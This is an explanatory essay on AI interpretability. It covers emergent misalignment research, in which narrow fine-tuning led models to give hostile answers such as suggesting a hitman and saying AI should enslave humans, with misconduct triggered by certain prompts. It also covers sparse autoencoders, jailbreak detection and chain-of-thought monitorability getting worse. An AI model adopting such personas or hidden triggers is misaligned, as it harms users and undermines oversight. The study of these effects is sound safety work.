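The accounts are still incomplete. The researchers have to run the model at least partway to see which words are active, and 30% of the two-step swaps failed even in the better models. Lindsey and colleagues found that faithfully describing even a simple answer apparently requires an "overwhelmingly large causal graph". The short version about Texas predicts the effect of the California swap but leaves out the direct route from Dallas to Austin and everything in the error nodes.

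## Narrow training that changed a model's conduct in general

In February 2025, researchers reported that a language model they had trained to do one bad thing had begun to do many others. They called this **emergent misalignment**. "Misalignment" means conduct that goes against human values or the developers' intentions. Unlike the jumps in test scores, this was a change in how a model treated its users.

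### The experiment and its controls

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, in this case 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. In one example, the user asked for a function that copies a file, and the code copied it but also let anyone on the computer read and change the copy. The answers contained only code, so nothing warned the user about the flaws.

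As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new programming tasks. The researchers then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. A second model scored each answer from 0 (totally misaligned) to 100, and answers below 30 counted as misaligned. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. In some of these answers, the fine-tuned model suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband and wrote that AI should enslave humans.

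Three control groups narrowed down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did "jailbroken" models, which were trained to comply with harmful requests. The third group was trained on equally insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a computer security class. These models did not become broadly misaligned either, so the flawed code alone cannot account for the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers matters. Giving someone insecure code without saying so is malicious or careless, but giving it to a teacher who asked for it is helpful.

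Later tests found some misalignment in the teaching group too. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) gave models trained this way prompts that resembled their training data, for example by saying that the user was preparing materials for a class. GPT-4.1 then gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, although its rate on the plain questions was near zero. For GPT-4o, the model in the original experiment, the rate was only 0.3%. The stated purpose therefore prevented almost all the misalignment in GPT-4o, but in GPT-4.1 its effect was partly to confine the misalignment to certain prompts.

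An early replication, *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, proposed that the training had only removed the model's restraints. In the first test, the model answered the question about ruling the world by talking about making kindness mandatory. One harmless answer is weak evidence, since about four in five of the original model's answers were not misaligned either. The jailbroken models also count against this reading, because they had lost their restraints and helped with harmful requests but did not volunteer harmful answers to harmless questions. The insecure-code models sometimes did volunteer such answers, yet they usually still refused openly harmful requests.

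### Who was surprised

Owain Evans, who supervised the project, said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours (*Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*) that he knew of no theory or argument that had predicted the result. Before publishing, his group ran a small survey asking people to predict the outcome, and the respondents did not expect it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a post about follow-up experiments, describes the respondents as experts and cites their answers as a sign of an "alarming gap" in understanding.

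*Nature* published the study in January 2026 and released the referees' reports and the replies under the title *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. One referee found the result "very surprising". Another argued that it was unsurprising, because Arditi and colleagues had shown in 2024 that a single direction of internal activity governs whether a model refuses a request, so narrow training could easily switch off refusal everywhere. Betley and colleagues replied that failing to refuse a harmful request is different from giving a harmful answer to an innocent one, and cited the jailbroken models as evidence.

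The sceptical referee already knew the result and had called the observation original in an earlier report. The survey was small, but it is better evidence on this point because the respondents had to answer before they knew the result.

### What "emergent" means in the name

The same referee wanted a different name, such as "narrow-to-wide misalignment", because "emergent" already had a meaning in the study of complex systems. Betley and colleagues kept the word, and in the supplementary notes to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* they defend it as a case of emergence with scale, citing the definition by Wei and colleagues. Training on insecure code had almost no effect on GPT-4o-mini, a clear effect on GPT-4o and a stronger one on GPT-4.1, which gave misaligned answers about half the time.

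That defence works, at best, for insecure code. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips, and found the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights. The effect generally grew with model size, but not in Google's Gemma family. Evans thinks small models may fail to recognise what is wrong with the code, and he says they are not immune to the effect. For the phenomenon as a whole, "emergent" is accurate only in the sense that the hostile answers arose without anyone asking for them.

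### A "toxic persona" inside GPT-4o

Betley and colleagues could fine-tune GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid service but could not see its weights. OpenAI's own researchers could. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, first reproduced the effect with bad advice on subjects from health to car maintenance, and then looked for its cause in four steps:

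1. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a relative of Haiku's stand-in, which gave them 2.1 million features for GPT-4o's middle layer.
2. They ran 44 test questions through the model before and after fine-tuning, and picked out 1,000 features whose activity had risen strongly.
3. They intervened by adding each feature's direction to the activity of the original model, to see whether it began to give misaligned answers. They discarded interventions that made more than 10% of the answers incoherent. This left ten features, which they also subtracted from the misaligned models.
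4. They read the texts in which these ten features were most active.

The strongest of the ten features was most active in quotations from morally dubious characters and in prompts that try to get round a model's safety training by having it play a role. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced their bad answers. In the set they examined, they could tell every misaligned model from every aligned one by how much the feature's activity had risen. Several of the other nine related to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

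Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase its factual errors, whereas strengthening one of the sarcasm features did produce errors. No single feature matched the full pattern of misconduct in any fine-tuned model, so it is too simple to say that one feature turns misconduct on.

Further evidence came from models that write out their reasoning before they answer. After being rewarded for bad answers, some of these models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their reasoning. The training only scored each answer and gave the model no bad text to imitate. Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is easy to bring about, perhaps because the model already contains a representation of it.

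### Why a whole character changed

Wang and colleagues argue that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. In their account, fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them, because that lowers the loss, and those characters also do other bad things.

This leaves open why the model does not learn the narrower lesson of being malicious only when it writes code. Evans answers that this lesson is less probable, because generally malicious people appear often in the original training text, while someone who is decent in everything except Python programming hardly ever does.

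An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose that, before fine-tuning, the model assigns a probability of 98.99% to its assistant being helpful, 1% to its being generally malicious, and 0.01% to its being malicious only in code. The helpful character writes insecure code unasked 1% of the time, and each of the other two does so 50% of the time. After two examples of such code, Bayes' rule gives the generally malicious character a probability of about 95% and the one who is malicious only in code about 1%. Both fit the examples equally well, so the generally malicious one remains 100 times as likely. If the user had asked for insecure code, and all three characters were equally likely to supply it, the probabilities would not change, which matches the result for the teaching group.

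Gradient descent does not carry out this calculation, and GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers most of the time. Evans says that nobody has a full explanation, since networks can learn narrow, almost memorised habits. According to the literature review in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Soligo and colleagues have avoided broad misalignment in fine-tuning by adding a penalty to the training objective. A model can therefore learn the narrow behaviour alone, but ordinary training tends not to produce that result.

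In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested whether these characters come from the original training text. In four open models, fine-tuning strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened those for safety and for being an assistant. Strengthening individual features made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for the likely sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

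### A shared direction, and where it fails

In 2025, Soligo, Turner and colleagues reported that open models that had become misaligned through different datasets had changed in much the same direction. The cosine similarity between the directions was mostly above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Removing the direction found in one model also reduced the bad answers of another. Turner and colleagues had already shown that a tiny modification can cause misalignment. They left the original weights alone and trained a "rank-1" correction to a single matrix. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, which has 25 million weights, such a correction consists of two lists of 5,000 numbers.

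*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found limits to this picture by comparing directions from a wider range of training data. The directions from advice and chat resembled each other, but they had little similarity to those from code and sometimes pointed the opposite way. In one test on the open model Olmo 3.1, with 32 billion weights, removing the insecure-code direction from a version trained on bad medical advice made its answers significantly worse, while removing that version's own direction made them better. So models share a direction, if at all, only when they are trained on similar kinds of data. Even then, similar directions do not show that the same components inside the models produce the behaviour, as *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) points out.

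*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced misalignment from narrow training but questioned whether it is a stable change. The result depended heavily on minor properties of the data. A few good examples seemed to cure the models almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the lengths matched, the models could switch repeatedly between good and bad conduct. The paper found little evidence of a stable internal signature. This is a reason for caution about any single direction or dataset, but it does not invalidate the findings from the interventions on GPT-4o, which shifted the model's answers both ways.

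### How far retraining reverses the effect

Wang and colleagues repaired a misaligned GPT-4o with very little good data. After 35 training steps on secure code, using little more than a hundred examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which was a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice left 0.5% misaligned. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misconduct were still slightly above their original level after 180 steps.

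Dubiński and colleagues showed that such repairs can leave some misalignment behind. They trained misaligned versions of GPT-4o on as many as 10,000 examples of helpful conversation, after which the models did almost perfectly on the standard questions. But when a prompt told the models to format their answers as Python code, 0.41% of the answers were still misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

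The problem was much larger when good and bad data were mixed from the start. With 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation, GPT-4o seemed fine on the plain questions but gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under the Python prompt. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The resulting model answered normally when someone was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when someone was bored on a fishing trip.

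### Explaining the effect and predicting the next one

Nobody designed the hostile answers. Betley and colleagues deliberately trained the model to write insecure code, but they expected it to learn only that.

Nobody is known to have predicted the effect either, although some forecasts became possible once researchers knew what to look for. Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad data and found that the toxic persona feature became more active at 5%, while the standard test still showed no misalignment. With insecure code, misaligned answers appeared only at a share of 75%. Dubiński and colleagues, using a different mixture, found that 5% insecure code was enough to cause bad answers under the Python prompt, so the feature may have reflected a real change that the test questions missed. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report that a model's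 internal activity before the narrow training could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) studies models trained with a special prompt to keep the bad conduct from spreading. Prompts bring the conduct back most strongly when they produce internal activity similar to that of the special prompt, and this similarity predicts their strength better than similarity of wording does.

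Researchers can explain part of the change. They have identified features that changed, and altering those features changes the model's conduct. They have not traced the steps from a question to a hostile answer in the way that Lindsey and colleagues traced the steps to the answer "Austin", and Wang and colleagues say that this may require work on circuits. A description much simpler than the weights, such as "more like a villain", predicts a good deal of the conduct, but nobody could have predicted from it that the word "fishing" makes a difference.

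Explaining an effect after seeing it is easier than predicting it, because investigators know which behaviour to account for, have questions that bring it out, and can compare the model before and after the training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had all these advantages. The black-box complaint, as stated in the argument's third step, is about explanation. Emergent misalignment is evidence against that complaint, since within months of the first report researchers had a partial explanation that they could test and use. Hargadon's remark about unpredictable abilities is about prediction, so a partial explanation of one surprise does little to answer it.

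The idea that training selects a character helped Evans's group design a new experiment, in which they trained a model on 90 harmless facts that fit Hitler's biography and it came to identify as Hitler. They had to adjust the set-up somewhat to make this work. They discovered another case by accident, when they trained a model to use 19th-century names for birds and it began to answer as if it lived in the 19th century, naming the electric telegraph as a recent invention. The idea explains this well enough in hindsight, but Evans says the group still does not know why it happens with some models and not with others.

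## Where attempts to read networks have fallen short

OpenAI's researchers found the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool used in much of the research on features. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared the tool with a far simpler method on a practical task. The simpler method performed better, and the team gave research on sparse autoencoders less priority. The test used Gemma 2, a language model whose weights Google publishes, so "black box" in this section means a system that people can inspect but do not understand.

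### How a sparse autoencoder works

At each layer, a language model's activity is a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder rewrites this list as a sum of a few features, which it picks from a very large set of candidates. Researchers were applying the method to language models by 2023, as in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) gives the usual equations, which in slightly shorter symbols are:

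z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)
x̂ = Dz + b

Here *x* is the network's activity and *z* lists how active each feature is. The matrix *E* computes those values, and ReLU replaces negative ones with zero. The matrix *D* holds one direction for each feature, so multiplying it by *z* adds up the active features and gives the reconstruction *x̂*. Training sets both matrices and the constants *b* and *c* so as to minimise

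‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, as in the training of Haiku's stand-in. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the *k* most active features.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose the activity is (2, 1) and the candidate features are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 0.4). Twice A plus B reproduces the activity exactly but uses two features. Twice C gives (2, 0.8), which uses one feature but has a squared error of 0.04. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.20 for A and B and 0.14 for C, so C is better. If λ is 0.01, the loss is 0.02 for A and B and 0.05 for C, so A and B are better. Whether the activity "contains" C therefore depends partly on the researchers' choice of λ.

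### DeepMind's test

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare with an autoencoder's. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind therefore chose a task that one can describe without mentioning interpretability, detecting whether a user is asking for something harmful. Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, wordings meant to get round a model's safety training. In some of the harmless ones, the user included alarming text but only asked for something like a word count. The researchers trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other collections, with jailbreaks and alarming but harmless requests that were not in the training prompts.

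The simple method, a linear probe, multiplies each number in Gemma's activity by a fitted weight and adds up the results. A high total means "harmful". The probe's score is the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher total than a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and above 0.999 on the new ones.

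Detectors built from the autoencoder's features did worse than the linear probe. A detector using a single feature could not separate the training prompts. One using about 20 features handled familiar prompts well but was clearly worse than the probe on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also fitted a linear probe to the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activity. The probe's score fell by 0.0018 on familiar test prompts, but by 0.048 on the new kinds of prompts. The autoencoder had lost some of the information that mattered most when the prompts changed.

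The team had expected the opposite result, because a probe with access to all of the activity can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples, whereas a few clear concepts should carry over to new prompts. The autoencoder did help to find one such pattern: a feature for question marks separated the two sets of prompts well, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this and similar differences before the comparison, which helped the linear probe too, so the test was somewhat harsh on the autoencoder. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could detect such problems about as well. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they described how promising gains repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong enough method to compare with.

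Smith and colleagues could not say exactly why the features failed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would not isolate it. Or the concepts may exist, but the autoencoder learned them badly or missed some, which better training might fix. The team suspected both. They concluded that sparse autoencoders were unlikely to transform the field and that researchers had probably invested too much in them, but they kept them as a tool for exploring puzzling behaviour.

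A linear probe needs labelled examples of what it should detect, while an autoencoder can find things that nobody thought to look for. DeepMind's task mostly measured how well a method detects something already specified. The linear probe won, but it did not make Gemma readable either. It shows that information about harmful intent is present in Gemma, but not the steps that produce it, and nobody designed the way Gemma represents it. The probe also does not predict whether Gemma will refuse, because harmful prompts were labelled harmful even when a jailbreak succeeded.

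### Whether the features are real

Researchers often use a language model to label features because there are millions of them. The model reads texts in which a feature is active and texts in which it isn't, then writes a description of the feature. It then uses the description to predict how active the feature will be in other texts. More accurate predictions are supposed to mean that the feature is more interpretable.

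*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) compared trained transformers with ones that had random weights and had learned nothing. Automated interpretability scores did not tell the two apart. One likely reason is that text itself has structure. Even a random network must respond differently to "Texas" and "Ohio", so an autoencoder can find a "Texas" feature in it. A feature that is easy to label is therefore poor evidence that the network has learned the concept, though this doesn't show that the features of trained networks are meaningless.

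In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data made from known features. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. The figure may differ for a language model, whose activity may be organised differently, but the result shows that an autoencoder can run properly and still miss most of the features in its data.

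Interventions, such as those on the toxic persona feature and Haiku's Texas features, give better evidence than labels do, because a network with random weights has no conduct or knowledge to change in this way. But these tests are evidence only for the features tested, not for the millions of others that the same tools produce.

Even with a perfect set of features, researchers would still have to explain the connections between them. Because networks spread each concept over several neurons, unrelated features overlap. An article on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes how this overlap produces "interference weights," which can make two features appear strongly connected even if they are never active together. A researcher who trusted such a connection would describe a step that never takes place.

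Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, surveyed what the field still lacks. The group included researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities. They write in the journal version that developers "in almost all cases" do not understand the mechanisms behind a model's abilities. Smith and colleagues cite the survey for a fuller list of the autoencoder's faults and add two examples. Weak activity in a feature often seems to mean nothing, and a feature can fail to respond to some cases of its concept because a more specific feature responds to them instead. Smith and colleagues also doubt that a model has one true set of concepts to find.

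### Wolfram's argument from irreducibility

These are all faults in particular tools, and better tools might fix them. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and the creator of the software Mathematica, argues that the problem is more fundamental. Many simple programs are "computationally irreducible", which means that there is no faster way to find out what they will do than to run them. This is close to Bedau's weak emergence. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram argues that training picks out irreducible computations that happen to give the right results.

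His evidence comes mainly from very small systems that he could draw in full. In one, each cell of a grid follows one of two rules, and a search procedure looked for an arrangement of rules that would produce a pattern lasting exactly 50 steps. It changed the rule in one randomly chosen cell at a time and kept the change unless it made the result worse. The search succeeded repeatedly, with a different arrangement each time, and most of these arrangements looked complicated and had no recognisable mechanism. A person could have reached the goal by placing the second rule in a single well-chosen cell, but the search normally missed that solution.

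Wolfram compares training to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around. The only explanation for the wall's pattern is that those stones were available. He concludes that people can trace every step of a trained network but should not expect a "global human-level explanation" of it.

Wolfram's experiments don't prove irreducibility. He infers it from how complicated the patterns look, but a pattern can look complicated because nobody has found the right way to view it. The network for modular multiplication seemed disorderly until researchers put the numbers in a different order. The modular addition network is a more direct counterexample to the general claim, because training led it to a short trigonometric method. Weight decay favoured that method, whereas Wolfram's search had no comparable pressure towards simplicity.

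If he is right about large models, his argument rules out a complete explanation of them, but not partial ones. He says that every irreducible system contains "pockets" of reducibility, where simpler laws hold, as in coarse-grained emergence. His wall has such pockets too, since a builder who cannot say why the stones form that pattern can still find out which ones hold up the window. He doubts that the pockets in a neural network will coincide with what people want to know about it, and only research on particular behaviours can settle whether they do. The step from Dallas to Texas to Austin looks like one useful pocket.

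### Ball's comparison with markets

Soon after Wolfram's essay appeared, the policy writer Dean Ball drew on it in *On AI "Black Boxes"*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. Some US senators had suggested that the opacity of certain AI systems might be unacceptable where the law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system operates. Ball replied that neural networks are "emergent orders", the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea of orders that result from human action but not human design. Markets are the standard example, and Ball adds crystals, evolution and brains. They develop without a plan, by trying many possibilities and keeping what works, and he thinks this is why they nearly always resist rational explanation.

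Ball also has an argument that doesn't depend on the comparison. A model has to compress an enormous amount of information into a limited number of weights, so it packs several concepts into the same neurons. He quotes Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, who suggested that most features may be so rare that researchers can never resolve them, like dark matter.

The lack of a plan is weaker evidence than Ball claims, as the modular addition network shows. Much about markets can be explained, too. An economist cannot predict every price, but can explain why a failed harvest raises the price of coffee. Networks should be easier to study than markets because researchers have full access to them. Ball knows this, and finds it telling that networks are still so hard to understand. The rare features are a more serious obstacle, because an explanation that leaves them out could fail in exactly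 the unusual cases that matter for safety.

Ball concludes only that networks may never be *perfectly* explainable, and he expects engineers to make them fairly or even very predictable. He therefore warns that laws demanding perfect explanations will age badly. His advice leaves room for a law that demands less, such as evidence about which information a lending model used.

### Amodei's bet

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, starts from nearly the same premises but reaches a different conclusion. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he also calls the mechanisms inside models "emergent" and compares training to growing a plant. He lists economies, snowflakes and human evolution among the systems that people understand in principle but not in detail. He concludes that understanding models is urgent, because developers cannot rule out dangerous behaviour in a system they do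 not understand, and AI was advancing faster than the research that might explain it.

Dario Amodei wants something like an MRI scan for AI that would probably reveal a wide range of problems, such as a tendency to deceive. He bet strongly that researchers would have it within five to ten years, and Anthropic set a goal for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He wrote that progress is "not an all-or-nothing matter", because each advance makes some problems easier to find. In one exercise, a team at Anthropic deliberately planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some of them using interpretability tools. He does not report whether the teams that used these tools did better than those that didn't.

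This is a good but partial answer to Wolfram and Ball, since doctors use scans without a complete theory of the body. But a scan also has to show reliably that something is *absent*, and partial understanding is much less useful for that. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, and Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts. By that estimate, Anthropic would have found about 3% of them, and the doubts about whether features are real apply to those too.

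The deadline has not passed, but the J-lens of July 2026 could not establish that a model is safe, so it was not yet such a scan.

### Networks built to be easier to read

OpenAI tried changing the networks instead of the tools used to read them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes it harder for the network to spread one concept over many neurons.

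The researchers set 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the matching quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without losing the ability to do it. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, "dense" networks that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks had 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head later uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the text.

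Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a list within a list. One opening bracket in 10 tokens gives an average of 0.1, and two give 0.2. But two in 20 tokens also give 0.1, so the circuit should mistake a long nested list for a short flat one. Gao and colleagues tested this on the complete network, and it did fail on long lists, as did dense networks of similar ability. Nobody had designed the averaging, but by reading the circuit, researchers could predict an error they had not yet seen.

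*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), by a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme, cast doubt on how the circuits were extracted. It repeated the main results with models trained on simple stories, but the same procedure also found a circuit for a nonsense task. In that task, the word after a sentence's opening clause had to be "is" if the clause was about a male character and "when" if it was about a female one. The circuit reached more than 95% accuracy with about 30 parts, compared with about 10 for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she". Removing parts of a network can therefore create an ability that the network did not show before.

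In another test, the model had to continue sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". The extraction procedure was run only on sentences with one male and one female name, and it often produced a circuit that chose the pronoun opposite in gender to the second name. With two male names, that rule wrongly gives "her". The original model was right on 81% of such sentences, so it must have been doing something else. The fault is in the extraction, not necessarily in the sparse networks. It matters less for the bracket circuit, because in that case the prediction held in the complete network.

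Sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the leading models. This supports a weaker form of Wolfram's claim that making a system readable reduces its power. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models and making sparse training more efficient. By late 2026 the work was still at an early stage. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many single weights in sparse models can be explained on their own, which is not true of dense ones. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) is an attempt to extract sparse circuits from dense models. Gao and colleagues concede that capable models may do complex tasks in ways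 that "fundamentally defy simple description".

### DeepMind's turn to practical aims

By the end of 2025, DeepMind's team had given up on explaining whole models. Nanda (2025), who leads the team and was first author of the modular addition study, presented the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Robert Wiblin wrote in his introduction to an 80,000 Hours interview with Nanda that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead".

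*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's new approach, which is to choose a measurable task connected to safety, try the simplest methods first, and develop more complicated ones only when those fail. The simple methods include asking the model, reading its written reasoning and fitting a linear probe. Nanda's example was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet notices that it is being tested, where adding a single direction to the model's activity worked better than more complex methods.

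Critics think this could deprive the research that leads to real understanding of support. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers who look inside a model take on extra burdens but compete with people who don't, so only work that improves a score survives. A commenter under the team's post added that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The modular addition study is a fair example of the work critics want to protect, since nobody needed a better way to add numbers. DeepMind's team does leave time for open-ended exploration, if researchers limit it and then check the results on a practical task. The post appears to be the team's latest public statement of its direction.

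### Reading what the model writes

One of the simple methods on DeepMind's list is to check a model's **chain of thought**, the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer, for signs of trouble. People or other programs can do this without access to the model's internal activity. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research helped to investigate after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, and wrote that the work would have been much harder without these transcripts, as Infobae reported in *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026).

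A chain of thought is text that the model produces, not a record of its computations. Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 did not match how it had added 36 and 59. Reasoning written before an answer is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, because the answer can depend on it, but the model may work things out without writing them down. In its post on sparse circuits, OpenAI called relying fully on the chain of thought "a brittle strategy".

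The company has since reported that this source of information is getting worse. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it acknowledged in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the model was substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought than earlier ones. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the company reported a further decline in monitorability on some tests for the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

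OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) suggests that this is a trend. The researchers studied how much models can work out without writing their reasoning down, and how far models can control what they write. Better initial training and some changes of architecture increase how much models can work out unwritten. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text from other models can increase their control over what they write. Both abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, but the researchers conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning. People can also watch what a model does or examine its internal activity, though examining internal activity depends on the methods whose limits DeepMind's test exposed.

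## The proposal to say "synthetic intelligence"

Some people end the argument by concluding that if nobody designed a network's computations and nobody can explain them, then "artificial" is the wrong word for the result and "synthetic" is a better one. But the proposal to say "synthetic intelligence" is decades older than large language models, and it originally had nothing to do with black boxes.

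The philosopher John Haugeland made the argument in *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985) by comparing intelligence with diamonds. Synthetic diamonds are real diamonds made by people, unlike imitation diamonds. Haugeland used "synthetic intelligence" to mean real intelligence made by people, which is what AI researchers had been trying to build until then.

Gem specialists also distinguish synthetics from imitations. The International Gem Society's *Understanding Gem Synthetics, Treatments, Imitations, Part 2* explains that jewellers have used coloured glass as a substitute for gems since ancient Egypt, but that glass is softer than many natural stones and splits light into colours less strongly. Over about a century, laboratories learned to make rubies, sapphires, emeralds, diamonds and other stones that are chemically and optically identical to natural ones. Joel Arem writes in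 *Understanding Gem Synthetics, Treatments, Imitations, Part 4* that the only significant difference between a synthetic ruby and a natural one is that the synthetic one comes from a laboratory.

### Simon's sapphire

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, probably made the comparison with gems about sixteen years before Haugeland. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) wrote that people would call a piece of glass "artificial" if its colour made it look like sapphire, but would call a man-made gem "synthetic" if it was chemically indistinguishable from sapphire. He added that people often make a similar distinction for rubber. The passage is in the third edition of his book. The first appeared in 1969, and in the preface to the second he said that he had changed this chapter only to correct errors, update a few facts and add transitions, so the comparison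 was probably in the first edition too.

Simon did not use it to argue for a new name. His dictionary listed "sham", "spurious" and "trumped up" among the synonyms of "artificial", and he asked readers to forget these associations and take the word to mean "man-made". In a footnote, he said that the phrase "artificial intelligence" had led him to the word, and that he thought someone at MIT had coined the phrase. *Will AI Succeed?* (William Rapaport, 2022) traces the phrase to a 1955 proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth College.

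The alternatives had problems too. Simon's research group preferred "complex information processing" and "simulation of cognitive processes", but the same dictionary defined simulating something as having its appearance without the reality. Simon decided that "it may prove easier to cleanse the phrase than to dispense with it", and expected that people would eventually stop using the word "artificial" to score points. The name has lasted, but people still use the word that way.

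### What takes the place of carbon

A synthetic diamond is a real diamond because its carbon atoms are arranged as they are in a natural one. Applying the comparison to intelligence requires something that a machine could share with a mind and that would make both intelligent. Haugeland had proposed a candidate in *Semantic engines* (1981).

He described a computer as an automatic formal system, a kind of game that has definite pieces, positions and rules and plays itself. His example was a solitaire game with 32 pegs on a board of 33 holes. The player jumps one peg over another into an empty hole and removes the peg in between. He then described a game with 33 dominoes and two baskets, "start" and "finish". At first only domino D4 is in the finish basket. A move switches three dominoes in sequence, such as D2, D3 and D4, each to the other basket. The middle domino and one of its neighbours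 must be in the start basket, and the third must be in the finish basket.

The two games match exactly, although they look unrelated. Each hole corresponds to a domino, and a hole has a peg in it when its domino is in the start basket. Each legal jump corresponds to a legal switch. Haugeland calls such games formally equivalent and regards them as essentially the same game. The material makes no difference, so someone who plays with the dominoes is not imitating the peg game.

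According to Haugeland, the guiding idea of cognitive science was that researchers could explain a human mind in the same general way as a complex computer system. If so, a silicon machine that carries out the same computation as a mind really thinks. In the diamond comparison, computational structure corresponds to the arrangement of carbon atoms.

This argument does not depend on emergence. The programs Haugeland had in mind manipulated symbols according to rules that people had designed, a tradition he later called "good old-fashioned AI". In 1981 he treated design as the test of whether something belonged to the field. If IBM wired and programmed an intelligent robot, that would probably be AI. If the chemical company DuPont brewed and moulded a "synthetic-organic android", it probably would not be, because nobody would have designed and specified it as a computational structure. A passage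 in a book by Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett, quoted in The New York Review of Books, similarly said that thinking machines would owe their powers to their design and their programs.

A trained network falls between Haugeland's two examples. People specify its architecture and training as computations, as IBM's engineers would have done, but they do not specify the method the network ends up using.

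### The same gem, applied to networks

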